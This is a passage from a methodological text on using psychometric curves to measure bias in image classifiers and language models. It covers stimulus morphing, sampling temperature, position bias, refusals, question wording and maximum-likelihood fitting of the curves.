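Researchers can also blend two text embeddings and generate an image from the result. Hu and colleagues did this with the prompts "a duck" and "a rabbit", using Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used diffusion model. They used five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7. At each value, they combined ten random seeds, which set the noise the generator starts from, with six guidance scales, which control how strongly the text affects the image. This gave 300 images in total. The method is convenient because it works for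 almost any two things with names and doesn't require aligning photographs.

Blending text prompts gives less control over the picture. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion*, found that evenly spaced text blends do not produce evenly spaced images. In their sequence from a lady wearing an oxygen mask to a lion, the lion dominated. Related concepts such as a dog and a cat blend well, but blending "an apple" into "a bed" produced something like a messy sketch along the way. They suspect this happens because the text only weakly affects the layout of the picture, which depends more on how the generator relates parts of the image to each other.

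He et al. also propose a measure of unevenness. A neural network estimates how different each image looks from the next, and the smoothness score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of these differences. Four equal differences score 1, while differences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 score 0.625. Plain text blending scored 0.75 on a standard set of image categories. Spacing the blends unevenly, with more towards the middle of the path, raised this to 0.80.

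Voices take more work to blend than pictures, because two recordings added together sound like two people talking at once. Audio-morphing software separates each recording into components such as pitch, timbre and timing, blends each component, and builds a single voice from the results. It works best when both speakers read the same sentence. A researcher can also blend the pitch and leave the timbre alone, whereas it is hard to change one feature separately in photographs.

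But each component needs a scale. The midpoint between a voice at 120 hertz and one at 210 is 165 hertz if the steps are equal in hertz, and about 159 if they are equal in musical intervals, which are closer to how people hear pitch. Both are legitimate definitions of α = 0.5, but they produce different voices.

### Graded evidence in text

Words do not blend like this. "They" has its own meanings and is not a mixture of "she" and "he". A paragraph that alternates between "he" and "she" reads like a mistake or a story about two people.

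A researcher with access to a language model's internals can blend the embeddings of two words, as Liang and Acuna did outside a language model. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) put blends of "apples" and "bananas" that matched no real word into questions for Llama 3 and several other models. When asked whether the fruit was red, the models moved smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the blend shifted from apples to bananas, which would make a good psychometric curve. When asked for the fruit's most common colour, several of the models answered "green" in the middle of the range.

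Green makes some sense as an answer, since both fruits can be green. But the middle of the continuum produced a third answer rather than a weaker preference for red or yellow. Researchers who had offered only "red" and "yellow" as answers would have fitted a curve through the middle without noticing this.

Leaving the words whole and varying the amount of evidence is usually better. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model favours candidates called Laura over candidates called David. The researcher writes two similar CVs, A and B, for the same job and puts one name on each. B always has six years of experience, and A has between three and nine. The model must choose one candidate to interview, and the researcher counts how often it picks A at each level of experience, then swaps the names and repeats the whole series. Here are some invented results.

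| Name on CV A | Name on CV B | Years at which A and B are equally likely to be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Laura | David | 5.5 |
| David | Laura | 6.1 |

The first row alone suggests that "Laura" is worth half a year of experience. But CV A may simply be the better one. Let q be the advantage of CV A and n the advantage of the name "Laura", both in years. The rows then give

6 − q − n = 5.5 and 6 − q + n = 6.1,

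so q = 0.2 and n = 0.3. CV A is worth about two months more than CV B, and "Laura" is worth about four months more than "David". A single unswapped test would have mixed the two together. The result is also easier to understand than a PSE of 0.47 on a scale of faces, because people know what four months of experience is.

Going from three to four years of experience probably matters more than going from eight to nine, and if the job advertisement asks for "at least five years", the model's answers may change sharply at five years. Names suggest age, class and ethnicity as well as gender, so a researcher studying gender needs many names for each gender.

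### The assumptions behind α

In all these methods, α measures how much of each cue went into the stimulus. A PSE can be interpreted as a bias only if equal steps in α are also equal steps in evidence and α = 0.5 is neutral.

Suppose a blending method changes the pictures slowly at first and quickly near the end, so that the evidence for the second cue grows as α². At α = 0.5 the evidence is only 0.25. An observer that switches where the evidence for the two cues is equal will have a PSE of √0.5, or about 0.71. The usual rule would count this as a strong bias towards the first cue, although the blending alone produces it. The curve is also 1.4 times as steep there as it would be on a linear scale, so the observer seems more sensitive than it is.

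In a more extreme case, the pictures might change abruptly between 0.4 and 0.5. Every observer would then switch answers in that range and have a steep curve. If ten models all have a PSE of 0.45, they might share a bias, or the stimuli might contain such a jump.

One remedy is to measure how the steps look to people and relabel them to match. In the object study by RichardWebster and colleagues, people saw two pairs of images from a seven-image sequence and chose the pair that was more similar. A statistical procedure called difference scaling uses many such choices to estimate where each image lies between the two ends. The researchers used about 2.7 million choices from 2,390 people to produce scales for 1,450 pairs of object types. Many scales were lopsided. Judging from the spread they report, the five intermediate images in a typical scale sat an average of about 0.12 too close to one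 end.

The researchers tested 12 vision models with the same procedure, and most of the models' scales were far more even. Relabelling a continuum to suit people may therefore not make it even for a model. This evidence is limited, though, because the researchers removed the models' later layers and so measured fairly basic visual features. They also calculated distances between the models' internal values instead of having the models choose the more similar pair.

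The way stimuli are morphed between two endpoints can change the sign of a bias, even when the observers and endpoints stay the same. Psychologists usually study how people judge ambiguous expressions by morphing a happy face directly into an angry one, which combines features that never occur together, such as a smile under an angry brow. The alternative is to morph from angry to neutral and then from neutral to happy, so that no face contains both emotions. *Emotion recognition bias depends on stimulus morphing strategy* (Vikhanova, Mareschal and Tibber, 2022) compared the two methods.

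The researchers used photographs of 20 actors from a research database and morphed each actor's face with both methods. The 136 participants included in the analysis saw each of the 320 images once, in random order, for three quarters of a second, and answered "happy" or "angry". The researchers fitted a curve for each method and averaged the PSEs. The two methods' scales have different units, so the table also gives the results as α, taken as the position between fully angry (0) and fully happy (1).

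| Path | Face at the midpoint | Reported bias | PSE as α | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | half happy, half angry | −2.06 (on a scale 100 wide) | 0.48 | towards "happy" |
| Through neutral | neutral | +8.03 (on a scale 200 wide) | 0.54 | towards "angry" |

Each result differed significantly from the midpoint of its own scale, so the same people had a happy bias or an angry bias depending on how the experimenters had made the faces. Vikhanova and colleagues suggest that even a trace of a smile attracts attention in the direct morphs, and that people often see a neutral face as somewhat hostile. A neutral expression is arguably the better midpoint, but "neutral" describes the actor's face, and viewers may see it differently.

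The two measurements had a correlation of 0.45, so people who leaned more towards "angry" on one continuum tended to do so on the other. Comparisons between observers are therefore safer than conclusions about the direction of one observer's bias. For example, a claim that one classifier has a higher PSE than another on the same faces is more likely to hold under a different morphing method than a claim that either is biased towards anger.

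The choice of stimuli can also matter. Giarratana, Kaliuzhna and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive coding occurs in object categorization*, asked people whether a noisy blend was more like a face or a house. In some blocks the blends ranged from 2.5% to 97.5% face, and in others only from 27.5% to 72.5%. The researchers combined three experiments with 87 participants and fitted curves to the blends that appeared in both kinds of block.

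The PSE differed between the wide and narrow ranges, though only by a median of 0.010 (p = 0.035). People leaned slightly towards "house" in the wide range and had no detectable lean in the narrow range. The slope was also steeper in the narrow range, which the researchers interpret as people adapting to the differences they expect to see. The shift in PSE might well have been larger in an ordinary experiment, because here both ranges were centred on 50% and participants got feedback after every trial that trained them to treat 50% as the boundary.

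A model with fixed weights cannot adapt in this way if the researcher sends each stimulus in a separate query, but it could if the researcher puts many stimuli into one conversation or includes worked examples in the prompt. This also complicates comparisons with people, who adapt to the range of stimuli even when the model does not.

### Checking the stimuli

A researcher should confirm that the model recognises each cue on its own before interpreting a boundary between the two. Hu and colleagues left the pure endpoints out of their main experiment, so they generated another 120 images of plain ducks and plain rabbits. Seven of their eight classifiers labelled all of these images correctly, and the eighth made one mistake. This rules out the explanation that the classifiers could not tell the generated animals apart, but it does not establish that α = 0.5 is neutral. Hu and colleagues write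 that boundaries need not fall at the midpoint of the text blend.

The share of answers for the second cue should rise steadily between the endpoints. A dip or a long flat stretch suggests that the middle stimuli contain something else, like the green fruit. A simple way to find out what is to ask the model to describe each stimulus in its own words, without offering two labels. Researchers should also look at each sequence separately, because ten sequences that each change abruptly at a different α will give a smooth curve when averaged.

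Using several source pairs guards against results that are peculiar to one pair. When Hu and colleagues repeated their experiment with elephants and rabbits, the classifiers' shifts were generally smaller, which more trials with the original ducks could not have revealed. For generated images, using several random seeds helps in a similar way, since the same α can produce a convincing hybrid from one seed and a plain rabbit from another.

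Artefacts in the middle of the continuum are harder to detect because they appear exactly where the PSE does. He and colleagues compared the intermediate images from text blending with the endpoint images, using a standard measure where lower scores mean a closer match. Plain text blending scored 118, and their best method scored 51. Any model that favours one label when image quality is poor will have a shifted PSE.

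A researcher can test for this by blending two different female faces. The blend has the same softness and ghosting as a male-female blend but no change in gender. If "male" answers become more common near the middle of the sequence, the model is reacting to the blending.

Other attributes must also stay the same along the continuum. *The social-sensory interface*, a review of how people categorise each other, describes experiments in which people categorised Black faces as male more efficiently than Asian faces, and Asian faces as female more efficiently than Black faces. If the faces on a male-female continuum also change in apparent race, the PSE may partly reflect that change.

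Such control is difficult with photographs. RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) point out in *PsyPhy* that nobody knows most of the physical conditions behind an image from the web, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a model's response. They tested vision models on computer-rendered 3D scenes, where the experimenter sets the angle and size of every object.

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach for faces in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. Their 18,000 images came from an existing set made with a GAN. Each of 100 random faces was turned into six matching ones: Asian, Black and White versions of a woman and a man. Each of the six was then varied separately in age, smile, lighting and head position. Nine people rated every image on each attribute to check that the changes had worked and that the face still looked like the same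 person.

The researchers used these faces to study CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared embedding space. They measured how close each face was to phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". Changing the smile affected the results more than changing the age, and lighting mattered about as much as age. Differences between individual faces had the largest effect, even within one demographic group. In a male-female continuum made from ordinary photographs, a difference in smiling could easily look like an effect of gender.

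The set contains no blends of gender or race, so it does not provide a ready-made continuum. But its matched male and female faces would make good cues, because they differ in little besides gender. A researcher could blend each pair, repeat the human ratings on the new images, and then test whether a smile or a change of lighting shifts the PSE.

This control is never complete. Hausladen and colleagues found that the demographic groups differed slightly in brightness, which the original ratings had not covered. A generator learns what a "woman" looks like from its training photographs, so the midpoint between its man and its woman reflects those photographs. Synthetic faces might also affect a model differently from real ones. Hausladen and colleagues found that their synthetic faces gave similar results to two large collections of real photographs on six common measures, including several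 of bias. None of these measures is a switching point, so a forced-choice test is still worth repeating with at least a few morphs of real faces.

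## Getting choices from a model

People answer inconsistently about the same stimulus, but a model often gives the same answer each time. A classifier with fixed weights computes the same scores for the same picture, and a language model set to output its most probable word is nearly as consistent. Like a single word embedding, such models produce a step instead of a curve, and the step locates the PSE only to within the spacing of the stimuli.

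Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, measured how consistently JEV answers repeated requests. JEV is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. When they repeated 493 requests, each to compare two texts, JEV chose the same text 98.6% of the time, and its probabilities changed by an average of 0.012. A researcher who sent every request 20 times and counted the answers as 20 independent trials would greatly overstate the amount of evidence.

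### Sources of variability

To get a curve, researchers have to vary something between trials, as Liang and Acuna did by retraining their embedding. Other methods take less computation than retraining, but each gives the slope a different meaning.

| What differs between trials | What a shallow slope means |
|---|---|
| The model's training | Models trained on slightly different text switch at different points |
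| The random draw from the output probabilities | The model's probabilities change gradually along the continuum |
| The draw, at a temperature the researcher sets | The probabilities change gradually, or the researcher chose a high temperature |
| The stimuli at each α | The stimuli differ in something besides α that affects the answer |
| The wording of the prompt | The switching point depends on how the researcher asks |

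Sampling answers from the output probabilities comes closest to a person's inconsistency, because the same model can then give different answers to the same stimulus. But a person's internal response to a stimulus varies, whereas a language model's internal response to a fixed prompt is essentially the same every time, and randomness enters only when software samples a word. A researcher who can read the probabilities doesn't need to sample, since the probability at each α is already a point on the curve. Twenty samples at a true probability of 0.5 would only estimate that point, with a standard error of 0.11.

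When trials use different stimuli, the slope depends partly on which ones the researcher chooses. A more varied set of faces spreads out the values of α at which a deterministic classifier switches, which flattens the pooled curve even though the classifier is the same. Varying the wording of the prompt, or the simulated participant the model is asked to play, has the same effect.

If switching points vary with a standard deviation of 0.06 between stimuli and, independently, 0.08 between wordings, the variances add, and the pooled data have a standard deviation of 0.10. The JND is then about 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a single wording.

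### Temperature

A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score, and a rule called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this rule to estimate how 12 models trade off risk and return when they choose between investments. They point out that it is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of noisy human choice, with temperature setting the amount of noise.

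Suppose that at τ = 1 the log-odds of the second cue over the first are β(α − PSE). Here β is the steepness of the curve, not the criterion it stood for earlier. At any other temperature the log-odds are

β(α − PSE)/τ,

which is still zero at α = PSE. Temperature therefore changes the slope and leaves the PSE where it was. The next table shows the percentage of answers for the second cue when β = 10 and the PSE is 0.45.

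| Temperature | α = 0.35 | α = 0.45 | α = 0.55 | JND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 38% | 50% | 62% | 0.44 |

JNDs measured at different temperatures are not comparable, and even at the same temperature they partly reflect how a company trained its model. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked models which of two European parties was more right-wing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave probabilities below 0.01 or above 0.99 in 74% of comparisons, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights. They note that training a model for chat tends to make its probabilities overconfident. If the stimuli varied along a continuum, such a model would have a very steep curve, and therefore a small JND, even if it could not distinguish the stimuli more finely than another model.

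Buchanan and Foster kept the temperature at 1 and switched off top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, the model would always choose a label with a probability of 92%, so the curve would jump to 0 or 100% near its ends.

The algebra covers only answers that the model gives immediately. If the model writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects every word of that reasoning and can change the conclusion. The share of answers is then an average over many different chains of reasoning, and the PSE may shift with temperature.

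### Turning output into a choice

An image classifier may return probabilities for 1,000 classes, so the researcher has to decide which classes count as each cue. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train many classifiers, has separate classes for hares, wood rabbits and Angora rabbits. Suppose a picture gets 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08 for these and 0.25 for the only class counted as "duck". The model's choice is "rabbit" if the researcher adds the three rabbit probabilities, which total 0.35, but "duck" if the researcher takes the most probable single class.

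The number of classes for each animal can also shift the PSE. If each of the three rabbit classes is as probable as the duck class where the evidence is balanced, adding the rabbit probabilities gives odds of three to one for rabbit. This raises the log-odds by 1.1, which moves the PSE by 0.11 when β = 10.

Models such as CLIP have no fixed classes, so the researcher writes a caption for each cue and counts the one whose embedding is more similar to the image's as the model's choice. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) used pairs such as "A flat image" and "An image with a pattern". To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 and applies softmax, so similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 become 73% and 27%. The multiplier works like an inverse temperature and affects only the slope, but the choice of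 captions can shift the PSE. If the wording of one caption raises its similarity to every image by 0.01, its log-odds rise by 1, and the PSE moves by 0.1 when β = 10.

A researcher can read the probabilities a language model gives to the answer tokens. One label can correspond to several tokens, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and Buchanan and Foster added up the probabilities of all of them. Companies often restrict access to these probabilities. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, OpenAI reports them for at most the five most likely tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and for none when the model reasons first, while Anthropic doesn't report them for any model.

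If the answers are whole words or phrases, longer ones are at a disadvantage because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.02 ranks above a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.10 and 0.15, whose product is 0.015. Averaging the log-probabilities per token reverses this ranking. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) describes this length adjustment as standard for models that do not follow instructions.

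The remaining option is to let the model write its answer and extract the choice from the text. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) prompted models that answered directly to give only "A" or "B". It prompted reasoning models to finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B", and the researchers took the letter after "Answer:". *From Retrieval to Weights* summarises earlier findings that the most probable first token often differs from the answer the model then writes, especially in models that follow instructions poorly, and that written answers are less sensitive to reordering and rewording. The written answer is also what matters when people use a model through its written replies.

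### What renormalising hides

Researchers who read the model's probabilities for the two answers usually divide each by their sum, so that they add up to 100%. This hides how likely the model was to give either of the two answers rather than something else.

| α | First cue | Second cue | Anything else | Second cue after renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 25% |
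| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 98% |

In the middle of the continuum, the model almost always gives some third answer, as when blends of apples and bananas produced "green". The last column still looks like an excellent psychometric curve with a PSE of 0.5, but that PSE compares two answers the model would hardly ever give. Reporting their combined probability at each α would reveal the problem.

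Buchanan and Foster reported that the two labels had a combined probability above 0.99 in most of their open-weight models, but only 0.76 in Llama 3.1 70B. One rewording of the prompt lowered this to 0.67. The roughly one quarter of the probability that Llama gave to other tokens may reflect formatting rather than a third opinion, since they note that some models begin their replies with symbols such as asterisks. A researcher can check this by reading a few replies.

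### Refusals and neutral answers

Models may decline to say whether a face is male or female. Dropping the refusals is harmless if the model refuses equally often whichever answer it would have given. Otherwise, let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of first-cue and second-cue answers lost to refusals. The log-odds among the remaining answers are

β(α − PSE) + ln[(1 − r₂)/(1 − r₁)].

If a model withholds half of its "female" answers and none of its "male" ones, the added term is −0.69, and the PSE rises by 0.07 when β = 10. These refusals alone would make the model appear biased towards "male".

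The remaining valid answers can be unstable. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which language models chose between descriptions written by a person and by a model. In three runs of the same comparison, GPT-3.5 gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers out of 500, and the share of its valid choices that favoured GPT-4's film summaries rose from 0.54 to 0.66 to 0.70. The invalid answers may not fully explain this rise, because GPT-3.5's preference for one position also varied between runs.

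Several recent studies have tested the effect of letting models give a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked a model to compare the value of lives in different countries. The answers produced a ranking of countries on a four-point scale with no neutral point, but the scores were much more uniform on a five-point scale that had one.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values such as privacy and truthfulness, and then between actions in dilemmas that set these values against each other. When they added the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends" to the first task, models chose them for 48% to 100% of the pairs.

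For many models, dropping these neutral answers made the ranking of values agree better with the forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that many of the forced answers about abstract values were close to arbitrary. When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlations fell to around zero or below, because many models gave too few definite answers to rank the values.

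Offering a neutral option does not always remove a model's bias. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found that models gave fewer definite answers to questions about social groups when they had a neutral option, but the definite answers they did give were still heavily skewed. When models said they were choosing at random, their choices were also far from balanced.

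They also compared forced choices between two people with separate questions about each person. For example, they asked "Who should be hired?" about Mary and James, and separately asked "Should the school hire Mary?" On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 70B chose women over men by 77 percentage points in direct comparisons, but showed almost no difference when asked about each person separately.

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that comparison reveals hidden bias. A ceiling effect could explain part of the gap between separate yes/no decisions and direct comparisons. If the log-odds of "yes" are 5 for Mary and 4 for James, the model approves them 99% and 98% of the time. In a direct comparison with the same difference of 1 in log-odds, the model would choose Mary over James 73% of the time.

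A model may rarely give a neutral answer even when neither cue fits. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that none of the four models tested on selection problems chose "none of the above" when a valid option existed. When no option was valid, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 3%.

Adding "neither" might also change the odds between the original two answers. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than both of the others, and the log-odds between the original two changed in every model, though mostly the preference became stronger or weaker rather than reversing. The safest design is to run the task both with and without "neither". The forced version locates the PSE, and the other shows how much of the continuum the model tends to answer with "neither".

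### Position bias

A question such as "Is this person male or female?" has to list one answer first. Let b be the log-odds advantage of the first-listed answer. The log-odds of the second cue are then

β(α − PSE) + b when it comes first in the list, and

β(α − PSE) − b when it comes second.

Setting each to zero gives measured PSEs of PSE − b/β and PSE + b/β. With β = 10 and b = 0.5, each measured PSE is 0.05 away from the true value. A researcher who used only one order could report a PSE of 0.45 or 0.55 for a model with no preference between the cues.

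The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or asking each question in both orders and averaging the percentages. Averaging restores the PSE, because the two errors are equal and opposite, but it flattens the curve. With p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ), the slope at the PSE is 4p(1 − p) times the original slope. The table assumes β = 10 and a true PSE of 0.5.

| b | PSEs in the two orders | Loss of slope after averaging |
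|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 82% |

In the last row, the averaged curve is almost flat in the middle, so the model seems unable to tell the cues apart there. But its answers still change just as sharply within each order.

Buchanan and Foster avoid this by averaging the log-odds of the two orders instead of the percentages, which cancels b and leaves the slope unchanged. This requires token probabilities, or enough sampled answers that no share is 0% or 100%. Otherwise, a researcher can record the order of the options in each trial and estimate b along with the PSE and the slope.

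The algebra also implies that position can reverse the more likely answer only near the PSE, where β(α − PSE) is smaller than b in size. Buchanan and Foster tested this with seven open-weight models. Each question described two investments by their expected return and risk, and each was asked in both orders. They counted how often a model picked the same position both times, using 180 pairs of each type per model.

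Position never decided the choice when one investment was better in both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices when one investment had a higher return and the other a lower risk, and 42% for pairs that had equal value under the researchers' formula. That last figure ranged from 27% in Gemma 2 9B to 59% in Llama 3.1 70B.

Denney and DiGiuseppe found the same pattern in 27,367 comparisons by JEV. Reversing the order changed its choice in 11% of pairs where its stated probability was between 0.50 and 0.70, in 1.4% of those between 0.70 and 0.85, and in none above 0.95. In Żatuchin's data, the position of the texts determined the choice on a median of 40% of items per run, and the share of choices for the first-listed text ranged from 11% to 92%.

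*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets always picking "A", whichever option is listed there, as a model's strategy for expressing indifference. Under this interpretation, averaging over the two orders correctly gives 50%. But a small constant bias toward one position would also produce this behaviour when the model has no preference, so the data can be explained without a strategy.

Larger models do better on questions with right answers. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took four-option exam questions and moved the correct answer to each position in turn. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for English questions without worked examples.

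| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap shrinks unevenly with model size when models answer directly, but fairly clearly when they reason first. The decline is weaker in other languages. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese.

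These results may not carry over to a psychometric task. A larger model can answer more questions correctly, so fewer questions are near-ties and position affects fewer of its choices. But a continuum always has a near-tie in the middle, however capable the model is. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical investments, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet picked the same label almost every time, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B split its probability roughly 58 to 42.

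Reasoning did not help with the investments either. Dividing Buchanan and Foster's estimates of position bias by their slopes gives the value of the first position in percentage points of expected return. Reasoning raised it from 4.5 to 14.4 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.9 to 6.4 in Ministral 3 8B and from 2.9 to 8.2 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B it went from 1.0 to −1.9, a preference for the second position. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that reasoning strengthened social biases in forced comparisons. A face halfway between male and female has no correct label, so judging it is more like these tasks than like answering an exam question.

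Another approach is to measure position bias separately and then correct for it. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, estimate it by repeatedly giving a model prompts with no meaningful content. The bias can be large. When they moved correct answers to the positions that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose, its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%.

But b may vary with the question. JEV leaned slightly towards the second text when comparing economic knowledge, but almost not at all when comparing uncertainty. Buchanan and Foster's estimate of b for Qwen3 8B changed sign between two selections of investments. Asking every question in both orders is therefore safer than applying one correction to all of them.

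If the first answer always has the letter "A", swapping the answers cancels a preference for the letter along with any preference for the position. To separate the two, the researcher must also swap the letters.

### The wording of the question

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues studied how well models that accept both images and text detect faint patterns. They used images of random noise, filtered so that the light and dark patches had a particular fineness, at 160 contrast levels from 0 to 0.8. They asked eight open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whether each image contained a pattern.

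The question had 25 wordings. Ten replaced "pattern" with words such as "structure" or "design", ten added adjectives such as "visible", and five changed the word order. The model saw 10 different noise images for each combination of contrast, fineness and wording, and the share of "yes" answers to those images gave one point on the curve. The slope therefore reflects differences between noise images as well as any randomness in the answers.

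For each wording and fineness they fitted a Weibull function, another S-shaped curve,

P(c) = 1 − exp[−(c/s)ᵏ],

where c is the contrast, s sets the position of the curve and k its shape. The threshold is the contrast at which half the answers are "yes", or s(ln 2)^(1/k), and sensitivity is one divided by the threshold.

The InternVL 2.5 models often switched between "yes" and "no" when the wording changed but the images stayed the same, while LLaVA-1.5 7B was more stable. Some of this variation may be reasonable. The stimuli are noise, so a model should arguably say "yes" to "Is there a noise on the image?" at lower contrast than to "Is there a design on the image?" The changes in word order are a fairer test of stability, because they hardly affect the meaning.

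Every version also used "yes" to mean that a pattern was present. A model that generally tends to answer "yes" would therefore have a low threshold and appear sensitive. Asking whether the image is blank would expose this tendency, just as swapping the answers exposes position bias, because "yes" would then mean that no pattern was present.

The researchers fitted a separate curve for each wording and averaged the sensitivities. Fitting separately keeps differences between wordings from flattening the curves, but the average may not describe the model under any wording. If one wording gives a threshold of 0.1 and another 0.3, the sensitivities are 10 and 3.3. Their average is 6.7, equivalent to a threshold of 0.15, which neither wording produced.

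Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that some models are much more robust to wording than others. They tried three versions of their investment question and estimated each model's risk aversion, which, like a PSE, does not depend on temperature. In Gemma 4 31B the estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. In Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0091, so one wording made the model look almost indifferent to risk and another made it look more risk-averse than most of the other models.

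## Fitting the curve and estimating bias with its uncertainty

The researcher fits a curve to the counts of a model's choices to find the PSE and the slope, then works out how far off these estimates might be. The invented counts below are for a model that made 100 independent choices at each of five blends. The last column gives the values of the best-fitting curve.

| α | Choices of the second cue, out of 100 | Fitted curve |
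|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 0.4 | 35 | 35.4 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 71.1 |
| 0.6 | 92 | 91.7 |
| 0.7 | 98 | 98.0 |

The formula for the curve is

P(α) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp[−β(α − PSE)]),

where P(α) is the probability of choosing the second cue at blend α. The PSE sets the position of the curve, and β sets its steepness. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of answers that go the wrong way even when the stimulus is unambiguous, so the curve runs from λ to 1 − λ instead of from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues fitted this formula to the answers of both people and image classifiers.

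With λ fixed at 0, the best fit to the invented data is close to β = 15 and PSE = 0.44. The slope at the PSE is

(1 − 2λ)β/4,

or 3.75 here, so near the PSE an extra 0.01 of the second cue makes the model about 3.75 percentage points more likely to choose it. The JND is 2 ln 3/β, or about 0.15.

The formula assumes that lapses are equally common in both directions. Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I* uses a more general version with a separate lapse rate at each end. Suppose a model labels 10% of plainly female faces "male" but never makes the opposite mistake. Its curve levels off at 90%, and with β = 15 it crosses 50% at an α 0.015 higher than the centre of the S-shape. The PSE is the crossing point, but some software reports the centre instead.

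### How the fit works

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. For any β and PSE, the formula gives a probability at each α, and these probabilities determine how likely the model was to produce exactly 11, 35, 71, 92 and 98 choices. With β = 15, these counts are about 100 billion times more probable under a PSE of 0.44 than under a PSE of 0.50.

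Fitting the curve by maximum likelihood takes into account that some of the five points are more reliable than others. With 100 choices per point, a share near 98% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 5 for a share near 50%. Simply drawing the curve closest to the points would treat them all as equally reliable.

Bayesian fitting adds a prior, which represents how plausible each parameter value was before the experiment. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a probability for every combination of values, and the middle 95% of the PSE's distribution is its interval. With 500 choices the prior on the PSE hardly matters, but priors can prevent absurd results when there are few data. For example, Wichmann and Hill treat all lapse rates from 0 to 0.06 as equally plausible and rule out higher ones. That limit suits attentive people, but a small language model's lapse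 rate might well exceed it. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) describes psignifit 4, a free program for Bayesian fitting that Hu and colleagues used.

The main alternative to this logistic curve is the cumulative normal, which Marsh and colleagues used for faces. The cumulative normal follows from normally distributed noise, while the logistic curve follows from log-odds that change linearly with α. The two curves have nearly the same shape. Fitted to the invented data, the cumulative normal gives a PSE of 0.441 and a JND of 0.157, compared with 0.440 and 0.146 for the logistic curve.

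The choice of curve matters more away from the middle. Wichmann and Hill's simulations in *The psychometric function II* showed that the type of curve barely affected the width of the intervals for the midpoint and slope, but could change the width of the interval for a point low on the curve by a factor of nearly two.

### The standard error of the PSE

Each level contributes information w = nP(1 − P), where n is the number of choices. This is largest where the model is most undecided. Let W be the sum of these weights, ᾱ the weighted average of α, and S the sum of w(α − ᾱ)². With λ = 0, the standard error of the PSE is approximately

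(1/β) √[1/W + (PSE − ᾱ)²/S].

For the invented data, W is 62.7, ᾱ is 0.451 and S is 0.62, so the standard error of the PSE is about 0.0085 and its 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.46. The standard error of β is 1/√S, or 1.27, which gives an interval of 0.13 to 0.18 for the JND. The PSE interval excludes 0.5, but this is evidence of bias only if 0.5 is the right reference point.

Such formulas can be inaccurate for small experiments, so Wichmann and Hill recommend a parametric bootstrap instead. A computer generates perhaps 2,000 new sets of counts from the fitted curve and fits a curve to each set. The simplest 95% interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting PSEs.

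### Repeated answers to the same images

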